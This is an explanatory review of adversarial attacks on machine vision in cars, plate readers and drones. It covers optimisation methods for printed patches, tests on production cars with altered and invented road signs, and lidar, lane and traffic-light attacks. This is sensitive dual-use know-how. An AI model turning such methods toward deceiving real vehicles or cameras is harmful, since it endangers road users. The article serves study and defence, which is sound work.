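# Adversarial attacks on machine vision in self-driving vehicles, traffic cameras and autonomous weapons

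## How can an image that people read correctly mislead a machine?

Machine vision is software that finds and identifies things in camera images. Cars use it to read road signs, traffic cameras use it to read number plates, and some drones and weapons use it to pick or follow a target. The software is now almost always a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes the weights on example images until the formula mostly gives the right answers. Neural networks do well on ordinary pictures, but someone with the right tools can alter a picture, or put a printed pattern into the scene, so that the network misreads it while people still read it correctly. An input altered on purpose in this way is called an adversarial example.

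Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a sign-reading model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Kalidasu and Ganapathy mounted a printed border behind a car's number plate, and in 13.8% of the photographs an open-source plate reader output a number they had chosen beforehand instead of the real one (*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, 2026). Xie, Fakih and colleagues printed a pattern on an umbrella, and a drone following the person underneath flew closer and closer instead of keeping its distance (*FlyTrap*, 2025).

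### From the camera to the action

The sign reader, the plate reader and the drone work through similar steps. A camera records a frame. A detector, a model that finds objects in an image, draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. For a road sign, the label is enough. A plate reader (a camera system that finds number plates and turns them into text, often called ALPR or ANPR) crops the image to the box and passes it to a second model, which reads the characters. A drone that follows people uses a tracker, which receives one picture of the chosen target at the start and searches for that target in every later frame. Conventional software then turns the output into a decision, such as "show a 25 mph limit" or "fly forward", and a motor, a display or a police officer acts on it. An autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and engages targets without further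 human intervention after someone activates it, needs similar steps if it works by camera.

An error in one stage of processing can cause errors in later stages. The drone in the work of Xie and colleagues cannot measure distance directly, so it follows a person by keeping the tracker's box at a constant size and moves closer when the box shrinks. The umbrella pattern makes the box shrink while the person stands still, and the control software, working as designed, flies the drone closer. The printed border of Kalidasu and Ganapathy affects two stages. It stretches the detector's box so that the crop includes part of the border, which then disturbs the model that reads the text.

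Recognition errors can also be filtered out before they affect what the machine does. A car's camera captures a sign in many frames, and Eykholt and colleagues assumed that the car would act only after something like a majority vote across them. So it matters whether an experiment fooled the recognition model in single frames (model-level success) or changed what the whole product did (system-level success). Much of the literature reports only model-level success.

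### The definition

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Write *x* for that list, *y* for the correct label and *f* for the model. The loss *L* is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is; training consists of pushing it down. The attacker pushes it up, by looking for a change *d* that solves this problem:

maximise L( f(x + d), y ), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every input i

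If the model gets *x* + *d* wrong, then *x* + *d* is an adversarial example. The limit *e* is the largest change the attacker allows in any one number. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) generalizes this definition to allow other measures of distance in place of the per-pixel limit. It also separates untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

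The formula uses the limit *e* as a fairly crude substitute for the requirement that a person should still read the image correctly. Stickers on a stop sign turn red pixels black, which far exceeds the limit, yet people still see a stop sign.

### Why tiny changes add up

Researchers treated evasion as an optimisation problem for simple classifiers (models that give one label to a whole input) before anyone applied the idea to photographs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended this approach to neural networks and other non-linear models in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They followed the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the model's score fastest, and tried the method on handwritten digits and malicious PDF files. In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013)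 reported the same weakness in large image classifiers and introduced the name "adversarial examples". For every network and sample image they studied, the researchers found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image.

These networks tolerate random noise much better than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Deliberate changes about 6% as strong reduced accuracy to zero. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in small "pockets" among the possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit.

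A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If *d* is the change to the image, the score changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, with one term for each input. An attacker who knows the weights changes every input by the maximum allowed amount, *e*, up or down to match the sign of its weight, so that every term moves the score in the same direction. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score then changes by *e* × *m* × *n*.

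A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If each weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, one input moves the score by only about 0.00004. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, together they move it by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If their signs are random, most of them cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or 0.015. Nobody could see either change. But if the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a stop sign, as it is in the simplest classifiers, the first change can cut the model's confidence from 95% to about 5%, while the random one leaves it at 95%.

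A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, so the attacker uses the gradient instead: *d* = *e* × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image). The gradient has to be calculated only once per image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a much larger *e* of 0.25, which leaves the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

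### A contested explanation

The linear account correctly predicts that simple linear models are vulnerable too, which the extreme complexity of deep networks cannot explain. One linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong. The account may also explain why several networks often misclassify the same altered image, since models that learn the same task tend to end up with similar weights.

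But real networks are not linear. Many consist of a huge number of linear pieces, with a bend wherever two pieces meet. If the linear explanation were right, there should be few or no bends on the line from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the bends on that line and found that the two images lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. That seems right if the assumption is that the network is linear over the whole step. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that many small aligned contributions add up, and the one-step method works whatever the reason. The figure of 5.9 is exact for a linear model but only gives an intuition for a deep one.

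*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single changes that fool a network on most images and carry over to other networks. Its proposed explanation is that the boundaries between labels run in related directions around many different images, so the same change can push many images across a boundary. A third view is that the changes are themselves meaningful. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that many networks produced for the same image. Much of the apparent noise cancelled out, and recognisable shapes appeared, in one case the outline of a frog. On this view, part of what the attacker adds is a faint picture of something else, although according to the paper other factors may contribute. The number-plate experiment fits this quite well. The border that Kalidasu and Ganapathy obtained contained shapes like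 written characters, and they believe it exploits the features by which the plate reader recognises letters.

These accounts don't exclude one another, and nobody has settled the matter. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) still listed over-linearity among the proposed explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, refers only to "some attempts to explain the phenomenon". No theory can yet predict whether a given pattern will work against a given product, so someone has to test it.

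### From pixels to printed objects

The attacks described so far require the attacker to edit the image after the camera has taken it and before the model receives it. Few people have that access to someone else's car or to a police camera. The alternative is to change the scene itself, which is harder. Eykholt and colleagues list the obstacles. Distance and angle change constantly as a car approaches, and the light changes too. The attacker can alter the sign but not its background. Printers don't reproduce colours exactly, and a camera may not register a very faint change, so the invisible 1/255 change in the worked example would be lost in printing or photography.

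*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) outlines how researchers tried to make adversarial images work when photographed. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues showed that some adversarial images survive printing and re-photographing, though with the phone held roughly straight on to the page. In 2017 Lu and colleagues objected that such attacks fail under realistic changes of view. Researchers responded almost at once by including those changes in the optimisation that produces the images.

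Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of asking for a pattern that fools the model in one picture, it asks for a pattern that fools the model on average over a whole range of pictures:

maximise the average over views t of [ log P( target label | t(x′) ) − λ × distance( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

Here *x* is the original object, *x′* is the altered one, and *t* is one randomly drawn viewing condition, such as a rotation, a distance, a level of light, some camera noise or an error in the printed colour. The first term rewards the pattern when the model outputs the attacker's label. The second penalises visible differences from the original, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. At each step the computer draws a new batch of simulated views, calculates how to change the pattern to do better across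 the batch, and adjusts it slightly. A detail that helps from only one angle is averaged away. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger and more visible change.

In the best-known example of this method, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and the correct label in 2. The researchers also printed a baseball meant to be labelled "espresso", which got that label in 59 photographs, another wrong one in 31 and the right one in 10. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. A computer had picked "rifle" at random from the available labels, and the experiment had nothing to do with weapons. The researchers knew everything about the classifier, which only had to name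 the object in the picture, a much easier job than finding it in a street.

The stop-sign stickers date from the same year and use a similar idea. Eykholt and colleagues averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone would miss some physical effects. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, up to 40 feet away, and their classifier output "Speed Limit 45" every time. Then they filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. They tested every tenth frame, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of them. However, the classifier was a small one they had built for 17 kinds of sign, and a person had cropped each image to the sign by hand. With random crops, the success rate dropped to about 70%.

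Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that no car receives neatly cropped signs. They ran two standard detectors on the photographs and videos from the sticker experiment, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that a detector has to place its own box around a sign and never does so very exactly, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and rescaled. Cropping the signs by hand had removed this variation from the experiment. A detector also takes in more pixels and more of the surroundings. They concluded that there was no evidence that any physical pattern could fool a detector, but allowed that one might exist.

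Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method worked against a detector. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) reached success rates of up to 92.4% against two detectors at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. Lu's group was still right that detectors are hard to fool. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) found that attacks on detectors carry over to other models and into the real world, but less reliably than attacks on simple classifiers.

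### Kinds of attack

Most physical attacks now use an adversarial patch, a computer-optimised printed pattern that misleads a model when it appears in the camera's view. A patch is not subject to the per-pixel limit *e* and can contain any printable colours, but its position and size are restricted. People can see the patch, but the attacker hopes they will not find it suspicious, which is why Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti.

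How much the attacker knows about the model makes a large difference. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradient. In a black-box attack, he cannot see inside the model, and Yan and Yin describe two methods he can use. He can send the model many images and learn from the confidence scores or labels it returns. Or he can design the pattern on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Biggio and colleagues had already worked out the second method, in which the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model on it, if possible with the target's outputs as labels, and attacks the substitute. Transfer has been inconsistent from the start. When Szegedy and colleagues tested digits altered for one small model on five others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

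Researchers disagree about whether to assume that an attacker knows the inner workings of a commercial product. Xie and colleagues argue that a white-box design is a fair starting point because an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no generally effective way to reverse-engineer the sign readers in cars, and treat attacks that transfer from other models as the realistic threat. They also found that patterns that transferred well between academic models mostly failed on cars then on sale. The two papers share several authors and concern different products, so both may well be right. A white-box result establishes that a weakness exists, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do without access to the model.

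Attacks also differ in their aim. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) describes both as new possibilities that came with detectors, in addition to the older attack of making a system mislabel an object. Impersonation is the hardest kind of mislabelling because the system has to report one particular wrong identity, such as another car's plate, rather than any wrong answer. Against a right-turn sign, the method of Eykholt and colleagues produced the intended label in 11 of 15 positions and some other wrong label in the remaining four. Kalidasu and Ganapathy cut correct plate readings by about half with a border designed for disruption, but their impersonation succeeded 13.8% of the time, even though the number they impersonated differed from the real one in just two characters. The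 drone attack fits none of these categories, because the tracker still finds the right person and gets only the size wrong.

### What is not an adversarial attack

Machine vision also fails when nobody is attacking it. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of armed conflict, Kwik (2024) remarks that a model might cope with the heaviest snowstorm and then fail because of a random bumper sticker. That failure is an ordinary error if the sticker is there by chance, but the sticker is an adversarial example if somebody designed it to have that effect. The two cases can look identical, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy point out that it may be hard to tell whether the dirt on a number plate comes from an attacker or from an off-road trip.

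Adversarial examples differ from blinding or jamming a sensor. A smokescreen blocks the view and a jammer drowns out a signal, so the sensor delivers little or no usable data. Wang and colleagues therefore separate attacks on the camera, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) from attacks on the recognition software. With an adversarial example, the camera works and the picture stays sharp. A person looking at the recording sees a normal scene, and the model may give its wrong answer with high confidence, so there is no obvious fault for the system to react to. The attacker also does not have to break into the software.

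*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker manipulates the input to a finished model, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data that the model learns from. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. Backdoors combine the two, because the attacker plants an association during training and activates it later with a trigger. Kwik cites a digit classifier that output "8" for any digit once a single pixel appeared in the corner of the image. A trigger on a road sign could look just like an adversarial patch, but the attacker would need to have accessed the training data first, whereas a patch exploits a weakness left by ordinary training.

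## Can altered road signs deceive the cars now on sale?

Altered road signs can deceive some of the cars now on sale, under some conditions. When researchers tried to hide signs from four recent car models, nearly every attempt failed, but one car missed certain altered stop signs every time. Attempts to make cars detect a sign that isn't there have been rarer but more successful. Most of these results concern what the car showed on its display. The main exception is a demonstration on two 2016 Teslas, in which a misread speed limit also changed how fast the cars drove.

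### Early tests on real cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman investigated whether altered speed limit signs could make a production car read a different limit. They had no access to the car's software, so they designed the signs to fool a model of their own and relied on the same signs fooling the car. At first they expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them, and kept about 100 that also fooled a second model. They chose the final set from these by hand.

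Morgulis and colleagues then drove a car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, over several laps in changing light, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and did so on almost every lap. A few made it freeze for about a minute, which the team had not expected and counted as a success. They counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, although it would be a success for an attack meant to hide signs. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the selection, so the rate for all 1,500 candidates could be far lower.

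The best-known test appears in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the computer-security company McAfee. Its researchers first fooled a webcam-based classifier with four computer-designed stickers. They then tried the same approach on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which read speed limits with a camera system from Mobileye, and it worked almost immediately. They removed stickers to see when the attack would fail, but a single short strip of tape still made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. The tape slightly changed the shape of a digit, so this version is more like a forged number than the dense patterns used in academic attacks.

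The error affected the cars' speed as well as the display. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, the camera passes the speed limit to Tesla's automatic cruise control, and both cars sped up. Press accounts disagree about how much. MIT Technology Review gave an increase of 50 mph, but Tangermann wrote in *Cruise Uncontrolled* that the cars drove at up to 50 mph in a 35 mph zone, an increase of only 15 mph. McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye more than four months before publishing. Neither company planned to fix the existing system, but Mobileye said newer versions of its camera could handle such signs.

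### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Tests of one car on one track, or of two old Teslas with the same camera, are weak evidence about other cars. Wang and colleagues therefore borrowed or rented four car models, all from model year 2023 or 2024 and from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They named five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but, by agreement with the manufacturers, did not reveal which four they had tested.

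Wang's team chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were the detector version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, an attack by Zhao and colleagues, and one by Jia and colleagues, who had reported in 2022 that theirs worked on one unnamed car. None of the three groups had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the models they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to explain the later results.

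The team designed each attack separately on two surrogate models, public detectors that stand in for the unknown model in the car. The targets were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the cars can display stop signs and three can display speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Three attacks and two surrogates for each pair gave 30 combinations.

The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph, the highest speed allowed there. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the car did not display the sign to the driver before passing it. An attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the car did not display the new limit as it passed, because these cars show a limit only once it applies. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

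| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed limit | Keeps a sign in memory for 20 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 6 | not supported | no |
| 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 3 | not supported | 0 of 6 | yes |
| 4 | not supported | 0 of 6 | yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 89.8%, but failed against every car, while the method with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Both successful attacks worked in all three runs, so car 2 was more vulnerable to these particular patterns than the academic models had been. Wang and colleagues speculated that the manufacturer may have tuned the stop-sign function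 to avoid false alarms, or that the car may contain an older model.

A single result of 0 out of 3 is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because an attack that works a third of the time would still fail all three runs in about 30% of such tests. But the 28 failed combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, which is hard to reconcile with attacks that work reasonably often on most cars. The researchers explain that testing one car took over two hours, and that with many more runs the sunlight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

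They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because they count the sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and assume that every model of a brand uses the same system.

### Sign memory

While investigating why so many attacks failed, the researchers found that some cars keep responding to a sign after it has been removed, which earlier work on attacks had not considered. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and car 2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed. Car 1 did not react this way.

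Ordinary tracking software drops an object after at most about three seconds without detecting it. These three cars seem to store a sign's type and position, and to delete them only after driving past it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The design makes sense because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it.

Once the car has detected a sign for just one second during the approach, it stores that sign in memory. A hiding attack therefore fails if the car recognises the real sign for that long, while an appearing attack succeeds if the car reports an invented sign for that long.

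To turn this into numbers, divide the approach into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. Let *x* be the probability that the attack works in any one segment. A hiding attack has to work in the first segment and in the second and in all the others. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

probability that hiding succeeds = x × x × … × x = x^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. It fails in one segment with probability 1 − *x*, and in all of them with probability (1 − *x*)^m, so:

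probability that appearing succeeds = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If *x* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, hiding succeeds with probability 0.5^5, or 3.1%, and appearing succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%. An experimenter who only counted frames would report 50% for both.

The number of segments is *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*), where *d* is the distance from which the model can recognise the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the time needed to store a sign. A faster car passes through fewer segments, which makes the sign easier to hide.

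An attack works better at some distances than at others, so Wang and colleagues printed the attacks again, tested them outdoors against laboratory models in six distance bands up to 30 metres, and combined the bands with a more general version of the formula. They averaged the result over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. In the white-box setting, the success rate of the attack by Eykholt and colleagues fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% for the system as a whole. It hid the stop sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a car with sign memory needs only one such gap to register the sign. The rate fell from 47.5% to 5.2% for the attack by Jia and colleagues, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for the one by Zhao and colleagues.

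### Does memory explain the failures?

Both formulas assume that the segments are independent, but neighbouring segments involve the same print, light and model, so a pattern that works at 20 metres probably works at 18 metres too. In the extreme case, where each attack either works for the whole approach or not at all, both succeed with probability *x*. With *x* at 0.5, hiding would then succeed half the time instead of the 3.1% given by the formula. The true figure presumably lies in between. Measuring in distance bands accounts for the differences between near and far, but not for the chance factors that all the bands share on a given day.

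A second simplification has the opposite effect. The calculation treats the share of frames in which the attack worked as the probability that it works for a whole segment. If a segment contains 20 frames and the model recognises the sign in ten of them, a system that needs only a few good frames will almost certainly store the sign, so the chance of hiding it would be close to zero rather than 50%. The recalculated rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates. Even with both simplifications, hiding a sign can never be easier than making one appear if the two attacks are equally reliable in each segment, because an attack that works in every segment also works in at least one.

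To support their explanation, Wang and colleagues compare results from laboratory models with those from real cars. When they transferred the three hiding attacks to six other laboratory models, the attacks worked in 39.1% of frames on average. After the correction for memory, this fell to 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on real cars.

However, memory cannot be the only cause of these results. Car 1 resisted all six attacks without a long-term sign memory, while car 2, which has one, was the only car that any attack deceived. Car 1 may still have a shorter memory, because the experiment only tested gaps of 20 seconds or more, and holding a sign for two or three seconds would give some protection against a flickering attack. The researchers describe memory only as one potential major factor. Another likely cause is that most of the patterns did not transfer to the models inside these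 cars. Separating the two causes would require the frame-by-frame output of the model in the car, which manufacturers don't make available.

Because Car 2 keeps a detected sign in memory, a pattern should have failed if the car detected the stop sign for even a second. Two patterns worked in all three runs, so they must have hidden the sign for nearly the whole approach.

The low speed of the test also matters. A car that starts 50 metres from a sign takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, the attack has to succeed in all of about 22 one-second segments at 5 mph, but only about 4 at 30 mph. An attack that works in 90% of independent segments would therefore succeed about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% of the time at 30 mph. If memory works as described by the formulas, the test on the roof was considerably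 harder for the attacker than an ordinary road, and the 6.67% may understate the risk for cars with sign memory.

### Invented signs

The formulas predict that a car with sign memory is easy to deceive with a sign that does not exist. Wang's team recalculated the success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks that Zhao and colleagues had published together. The hiding attack looked much stronger when success was counted by frames. After the correction for memory, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time in the white-box setting and 64.2% after transfer, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack.

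These figures are calculated, but a test on production cars followed in November 2025. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an AI image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector reports as a road sign. They designed the pictures using a public detector and tried them on two production cars from leading brands. One was meant to appear as a 5 km/h speed limit and another as a "children crossing" sign.

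The researchers drove each car past a picture ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear so that they would not count one success twice. The false sign appeared in 97% of the runs. The pictures therefore deceived the complete sign-reading product as far as the display, but the results do not show that either car slowed down.

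Ma and colleagues also tested whether people see a sign in these pictures. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the image contained a real sign, compared with 90% when shown a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many people would probably find such a picture odd but not mistake it for a road sign.

Sign memory should make appearing attacks succeed more often than hiding attacks, which fits the rates of 97% and 6.67%. But the two studies used different attacks and only partly the same kinds of sign. The newer pictures also transferred unusually well between laboratory models, for reasons the researchers say they do not understand. A cleaner test would use the same method to create both a hiding attack and an appearing attack, then try them on the same car. Two cars are also a small sample. In tests with a separate camera and a laboratory model, the false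 stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. The researchers calculated that sign memory would turn even the lower rate into complete success on a real car, but they did not try it at night.

Other recent attacks were not tested against production cars. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, placed patterns along the edges of signs, where drivers are less likely to look. They photographed printed signs from various distances and angles and fooled four sign classifiers, with success rates of up to 90%. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras record. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time on average for almost all of the camera positions tested. The researchers also drove past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h, but the car only carried their camera,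 and they did not test its own sign reader. The results of Wang's team give reason to doubt that such rates would carry over to a production car.

### What a wrong sign does to the car

In most cars on sale, sign recognition is part of a driver-assistance system, which informs or supports a driver who remains responsible. If such a car misses a stop sign, the symbol does not appear on the dashboard. The driver can still read the sign, so the harm depends on how much drivers rely on the display. McAfee switched from stop signs to speed limits because cars in 2020 did not yet brake automatically for stop signs.

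Speed limits can have a more direct effect. If the cruise control uses a misread limit, as it did in the two Teslas, the car may accelerate before the driver notices anything wrong. Ma and colleagues warn that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could instead make an automated vehicle slow down suddenly and be hit from behind.

A self-driving car has no driver to notice if it misses a stop sign. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested altered stop signs on a simulated car in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car recognised an ordinary stop sign and stopped in the right place. When the researchers replaced the sign with versions altered by published methods, the car recognised them late, braked late and drove past. The experiment shows how a recognition error can affect braking, but not how often this would happen in a real self-driving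 car, which uses more information than a single camera model provides. Even with the ordinary sign, the model's detection rate was only 75%.

The simulation also points to a limit of the system-level figures for hiding attacks. Wang's team counted an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it. That is a reasonable test for a display, but a car that has to brake needs to recognise the sign earlier. The white-box attack whose success rate fell to 6.6% hid the sign in nearly every frame until the camera was 20 metres away. A car travelling at 30 mph that first recognises a stop sign at 20 metres has to brake hard to stop in time, at about 4.5 metres per second squared, even if it reacts instantly. At 15 metres the figure rises to 6. An attack that fails against the display could therefore still delay a self-driving car enough to make it brake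 sharply or overshoot the line.

Whether overshooting leads to a collision depends on what else the car detects. Ismail (2026) argues in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car would still sense cross traffic and brake if a stop sign were obscured, though the article is mainly about written commands that mislead vision-language models. The argument is plausible when the other vehicle is in plain view, but sensing cross traffic helps less if a parked van hides that vehicle until the last moment. If a car misreads a speed limit sign outside a school, there is no cross traffic to make it slow down.

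A false stop sign causes a different problem, because the car stops where other drivers do not expect it to. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, also in CARLA, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older kinds never did. The car recognised the one older pattern shown for comparison only at short range, too late to affect its driving decision. The new one worked from much further away and over many more frames. The researchers did not repeat the test with a real self-driving car on a road.

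## What else can deceive a self-driving vehicle, and could it cause a crash?

A self-driving car also has to find other road users, follow its lane, read traffic lights and judge distances, and researchers have deceived machine vision in all of these tasks. A few of the attacks changed how a real car drove. So far, the attacks have caused collisions only in simulations and staged tests, and investigators do not appear to have traced any crash on a public road to deliberate visual deception.

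### Hidden and invented obstacles

A detector considers many possible boxes in each image and discards those with a confidence score below some threshold. An attacker can make it report a pedestrian who isn't there by raising just one box's score above the threshold, but hiding a real pedestrian requires pushing the score of every box around that person below it.

A flat image can make a car slow down for a person who isn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X with its driver assistance switched on. The car identified the image as a person and slowed from 18 to 14 mph. The experiment tested a complete product, but the slowdown was far from an emergency stop.

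According to Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability*, researchers aimed a carefully timed laser at a lidar sensor and deleted its data for stationary obstacles and moving pedestrians. They could also keep the laser on a slow-moving vehicle. In their simulation of the car's decisions, the car kept accelerating towards a pedestrian it could no longer detect. This is an attack on the sensor rather than an adversarial example, and the attacker needs roadside equipment that can follow the car.

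False shadows can also mislead lidar detectors. An object blocks the laser pulses and leaves an empty region, or "shadow", behind it. Detectors learn to treat these shadows as evidence of an object without being explicitly trained to. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created false shadows with materials that lidar measures poorly. In physical tests, the false shadows misled detectors in up to 100% of cases at 10 metres.

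*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* describes objects that hide a vehicle by acting on lidar, camera and radar together, even though a car with several kinds of sensor should be harder to deceive. The tests used a real vehicle as a testbed, which makes them stronger evidence than a simulation, but a research vehicle does not necessarily run the same software as a robotaxi.

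### Lane markings and traffic lights

Lane-keeping software estimates where the lane runs and steers towards its centre, correcting itself many times a second. A small but steady error in the estimate therefore moves the car sideways.

In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot followed them into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern because a driver can take over at any time. Whether a driver can do so in time depends on how quickly the car leaves its lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues designed road patches that look like dirt and tested them against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The attack succeeded in over 97.5% of cases and took 0.9 seconds on average, while road engineers commonly allow a driver 2.5 seconds to react. In simulation the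 car crashed every time, even with automatic emergency braking.

The Tesla changed lanes, but the researchers had studied that one car in detail and did not measure how often the effect happens. Sato and colleagues measured it carefully, but they had full knowledge of the software and did most of their testing on a computer. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, notes that there has been little real-world testing across the field.

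Traffic lights are harder to alter than signs because an attacker can't easily put a sticker on a lamp, but he can aim a laser at the camera instead. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a flickering laser can add a coloured band to some of the rows. *Rolling Colors*, a 2022 paper, used this effect to lay a band over the traffic light in the image. In tests on two recognition systems and five cameras, the best success rate was 86.25% for turning green into red and 30% for turning red into green. Turning red into green is more dangerous because the car may drive into cross traffic, whereas a false red makes it stop needlessly at a junction, where it may be hit from behind.

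### How far away is it?

A single camera records the direction of an object but not its distance, so a neural network has to infer the distance from perspective cues, such as how large a car looks and where its wheels meet the road. *π-Jack* manipulated these cues without access to the models' internals and increased the average depth error by more than 14 metres. In a simulation of a complete driving system, the attack led to bad lane changes, sudden braking and collisions.

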